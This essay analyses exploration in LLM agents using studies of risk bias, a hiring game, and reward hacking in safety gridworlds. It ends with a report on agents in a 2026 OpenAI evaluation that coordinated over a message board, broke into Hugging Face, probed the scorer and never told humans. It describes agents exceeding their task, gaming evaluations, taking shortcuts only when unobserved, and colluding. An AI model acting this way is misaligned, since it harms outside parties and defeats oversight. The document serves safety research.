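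In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people on tasks like the second version. One task offered a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that won 1 point with probability 0.9 and otherwise lost 10. The gamble loses 0.1 points on average, but people took it 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%. With the signs reversed, the gamble gained 0.1 points on average, but people took it only 28% of the time and the models 14% to 49%. Because players give too little weight to rare results, the same player can look risk-seeking in one task and risk-averse in another. The models mostly followed the latest outcome, while people took more of the past into account.

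Other studies have some of what is needed. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave 20 models ready-made histories of payoffs, so the models could not stop sampling early. Li and colleagues found that in the Iowa Gambling Task, how often a deck gave penalties affected models' choices more than people's. This might reflect early avoidance or a simple dislike of frequent losses.

The design in Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, comes closer. A model received nine offers of programming work in a row. If it accepted one, it gained $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. If it declined, it never learned whether it would have succeeded. Many of the larger models accepted fewer offers with experience, as the hot stove effect predicts. But they started out overconfident and could complete only half the tasks, so more caution was usually right. By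 the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. To find the effect in such data, researchers would have to check whether models with unlucky early failures went on to decline work they could have done.

Some evidence suggests the opposite habit, in which models respond too little to bad results. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 played a game in which they chose between two planets 250 times. Each visit won or lost 100 coins, and the better planet changed during the game. After a loss, the models switched planets 4% to 24% of the time, compared with 50% for people. After the better planet changed, people kept choosing the old one for about three turns, Gemini and GPT-5.2 for seven to eleven, and DeepSeek for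 longer.

Choosing the same planet again after one loss is often sensible, because even the better planet lost 20% of the time. Gemini won about as often as people did in the less predictable version of the game. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Still, a learner that hardly reacts to a loss is unlikely to abandon a risky option after one bad result. An older study by Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, is consistent with this, because the models it tested learned more from better-than-expected results than from worse-than-expected ones.

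These findings do not rule out the hot stove effect. In 2024 tests, GPT-4 sometimes pressed the best of five buttons a few times and never went back to it. A model could easily both drop an option that starts badly and stick with one that has worked well in the past.

### How small chances of harm add up

When an agent's exploration causes harm, some of the harm falls on people who had no say in it. Suppose each new action an agent tries has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% after 100 actions and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63% after 1,000. As with rare routes, a test of 100 actions would usually include no harmful ones.

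The 0.1% is invented, so the calculation is only an illustration. Its results depend heavily on the assumption that the actions' risks are independent. Suppose instead that whether the actions are harmful depends entirely on one hidden fact, such as whether the agent is connected to live customer records or to a copy. Then either all the actions are harmful or none are, so 1,000 actions are no more likely to cause harm than one, but any harm would be much greater. At the other extreme, if a run could never contain more than one harmful action, the chance of harm would be 10% after 100 actions and 100% after 1,000.

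New actions also differ in how dangerous they are. Reading a file rarely hurts anyone, but deleting one or sending a message might. An agent could run hundreds of searches with almost no chance of harm and then cause serious damage with a single command. The number of actions it tries is therefore a poor measure of risk unless we also know what they were and whether anyone could undo them.

The calculation also leaves out what the agent learns. Suppose it spends 20 of its 100 actions on checks that each have a 0.01% chance of causing harm, and what it finds halves the chance of harm from each of the other 80. The chance of any harm falls from 9.5% to about 4.1%. In that case, the agent that explores is safer, because it makes low-risk checks before it takes consequential actions.

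### Harm from too little exploration

An agent that commits early to a wrong plan can do damage without trying anything new. It might assume that a folder holds old copies and delete it, when opening one file would have shown otherwise. An agent can also do harm when there is nothing to explore, as GPT-4o did when it attacked a rival in the Sugarscape trials that had no food.

Agents may become less inclined to check their work as a task goes on. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chances of success after every tool call in a set of programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models they tested grew more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. The study measured stated confidence, not how often the agents checked their work, but an agent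 that wrongly believes it will succeed has little reason to look for a mistake.

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of narrow exploration that could harm other people. Language models played a hiring game with 40 rounds, each offering a job and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups. Every applicant had a 90% chance of doing well in every job, but the players didn't know this. The researchers scored how strongly players sorted the groups into different kinds of job, from 0 if each group's hires were spread evenly over the four kinds to 2 if each group worked in only one.

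| Who chose | Sorting score |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models of 2025, average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The groups' positions varied from run to run, so the models had not simply taken a pattern from the invented names. They seem to have repeated whatever worked early on. Wu and colleagues cite a paper by Denrell and March on how this kind of learning produces bias. However, the game does not test the hot stove effect, because it offers no safe option and failures are rare.

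Every applicant was equally good, so repeating an early success did not reduce the players' rewards, and the models played perfectly by the usual measure of regret. In a real labour market, the same behaviour would harm applicants who never got a chance at certain jobs. An agent can therefore have low regret without having explored enough for everyone its choices affect. When the researchers lowered the chance of success to 10%, the models tried more combinations and generally sorted the groups less. Raising the temperature hardly helped. Telling the model that diversity was part of its goal worked most reliably.

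### Shortcuts in the safety gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) argue that too little exploration causes a different problem, in which agents earn reward in ways the designer did not intend. They adapted nine small grid worlds that researchers built in 2017 to study safety in simpler learning systems. In some, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted.

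In one world, the shortest path crosses a forbidden square. Crossing it reduces the agent's visible reward only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score includes the penalty every time. Çağatan and Zhao tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, without telling them the goal or the rewards. All four preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5 mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score.

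In another world, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. GPT-5 mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. The reasoning version of Qwen3 completed laps. Part of the trouble was that the models had to guess the task. Telling the other version of Qwen3 to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that the reasoning version reached without being told.

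One of the nine worlds tests how agents handle the danger of exploring. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. All four models scored close to the maximum, but the world is tiny and water is an obvious hazard that any model's training text would describe.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to earn the visible reward. These models found the shortcut early and settled on it. Adding an instruction to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move increased exploration at first, but the trained model still ended up taking the shortcut. The researchers did not try this instruction on the four larger models, so their results don't show how it would affect an agent that is already trained.

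Too little exploration is a good explanation for the failure on the track. The back-and-forth trick earned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models about 22 points of visible reward, while full laps would have earned about 50, so a model that had discovered laps would have had reason to prefer them. Too little exploration explains less in the world with the supervisor. When nobody is watching, the shortcut earns more visible reward, so even a model that had explored every path would have no reason to avoid it.

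The largest trained model's visible reward reached about 40, roughly the maximum, but its hidden score was only about 25. An agent could get those two scores by taking the safe path when the supervisor was present and the shortcut otherwise. More exploration under a faulty reward may therefore teach an agent when it can take a shortcut without being penalized.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents going beyond their task occurred in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They reported their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and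 collaboration*.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a very persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. An estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for another way to pass, and while searching they discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

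Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the program that scored their work, or access to it, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, 44 showed what the report calls opportunistic exploration, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, but the main one was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

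These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did the labelling, and the investigators did not have time to check its labels closely. They also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records it read.

### Exploration, goal pursuit or both

The agents were exploring, since they did not know how their work would be scored and tried hard to find out. Some damaged or ended their own runs in experiments whose results only other agents could use, which is an extreme case of giving up a likely reward for information. Wijk and colleagues add that agents often had no clear explanation of how the attack would help, and acted in the general hope of finding something interesting.

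The agents were also trying to pass the evaluation, and most of what they tried to learn concerned the scorer. One of the main organisers seemed to give up on the attack when it turned up nothing that would help with passing. Activity fell soon afterwards, but this is weaker evidence of the agents' goal because many of them stopped running at about the same time, probably shut down by something outside the evaluation.

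The two explanations are compatible, since the goal directed the exploration. The agents had to keep pursuing a passing score and be willing to look almost anywhere for a way to get one. Curiosity alone would have led them in many directions, and a fixed plan would have failed at the first impossible task.

The agents also explored narrowly in some respects. Together they had found a way to produce the answers the evaluation required, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI used no such check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. Much of their later effort was based on this mistaken belief. The investigators also found that the agents did not try to notify any human and very rarely considered it. Hardly any agent seems to have thought of reporting that a task was impossible, which would have taken little effort and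 done no harm.

Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did, so lack of awareness does not explain the attack. However, one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data, saying it would be manipulative. The agent that had asked for permission accepted the veto. Some agents therefore ruled out certain actions while continuing to search, which suggests that agents can still explore when there are limits on what they may try.

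The incident also shows why treating each agent's chance of causing harm as independent can be misleading. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. Once one agent had found a way to proceed, hundreds of others no longer had to discover it themselves. An evaluator who multiplied the risk from a single isolated agent by the number of agents would have missed this effect.

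We can't tell from the records whether a greater tendency to explore caused the break-in. There was no comparison with agents given tasks they could complete, or with people or less persistent agents given the same impossible tasks. Researchers could run such comparisons safely in a closed simulation. They could also vary whether the instructions offer an agent credit for reporting that a task is impossible. If offering credit removed most of the unauthorised searching, the main problem would be what the agents thought they had to achieve.

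System cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model, require similar care. An agent may take an unrequested action because it is seeking information, has found a shortcut, or has misunderstood the instructions. A count of such actions measures exploration only if the developer also reports what the agent was trying to learn and how often it had the opportunity.
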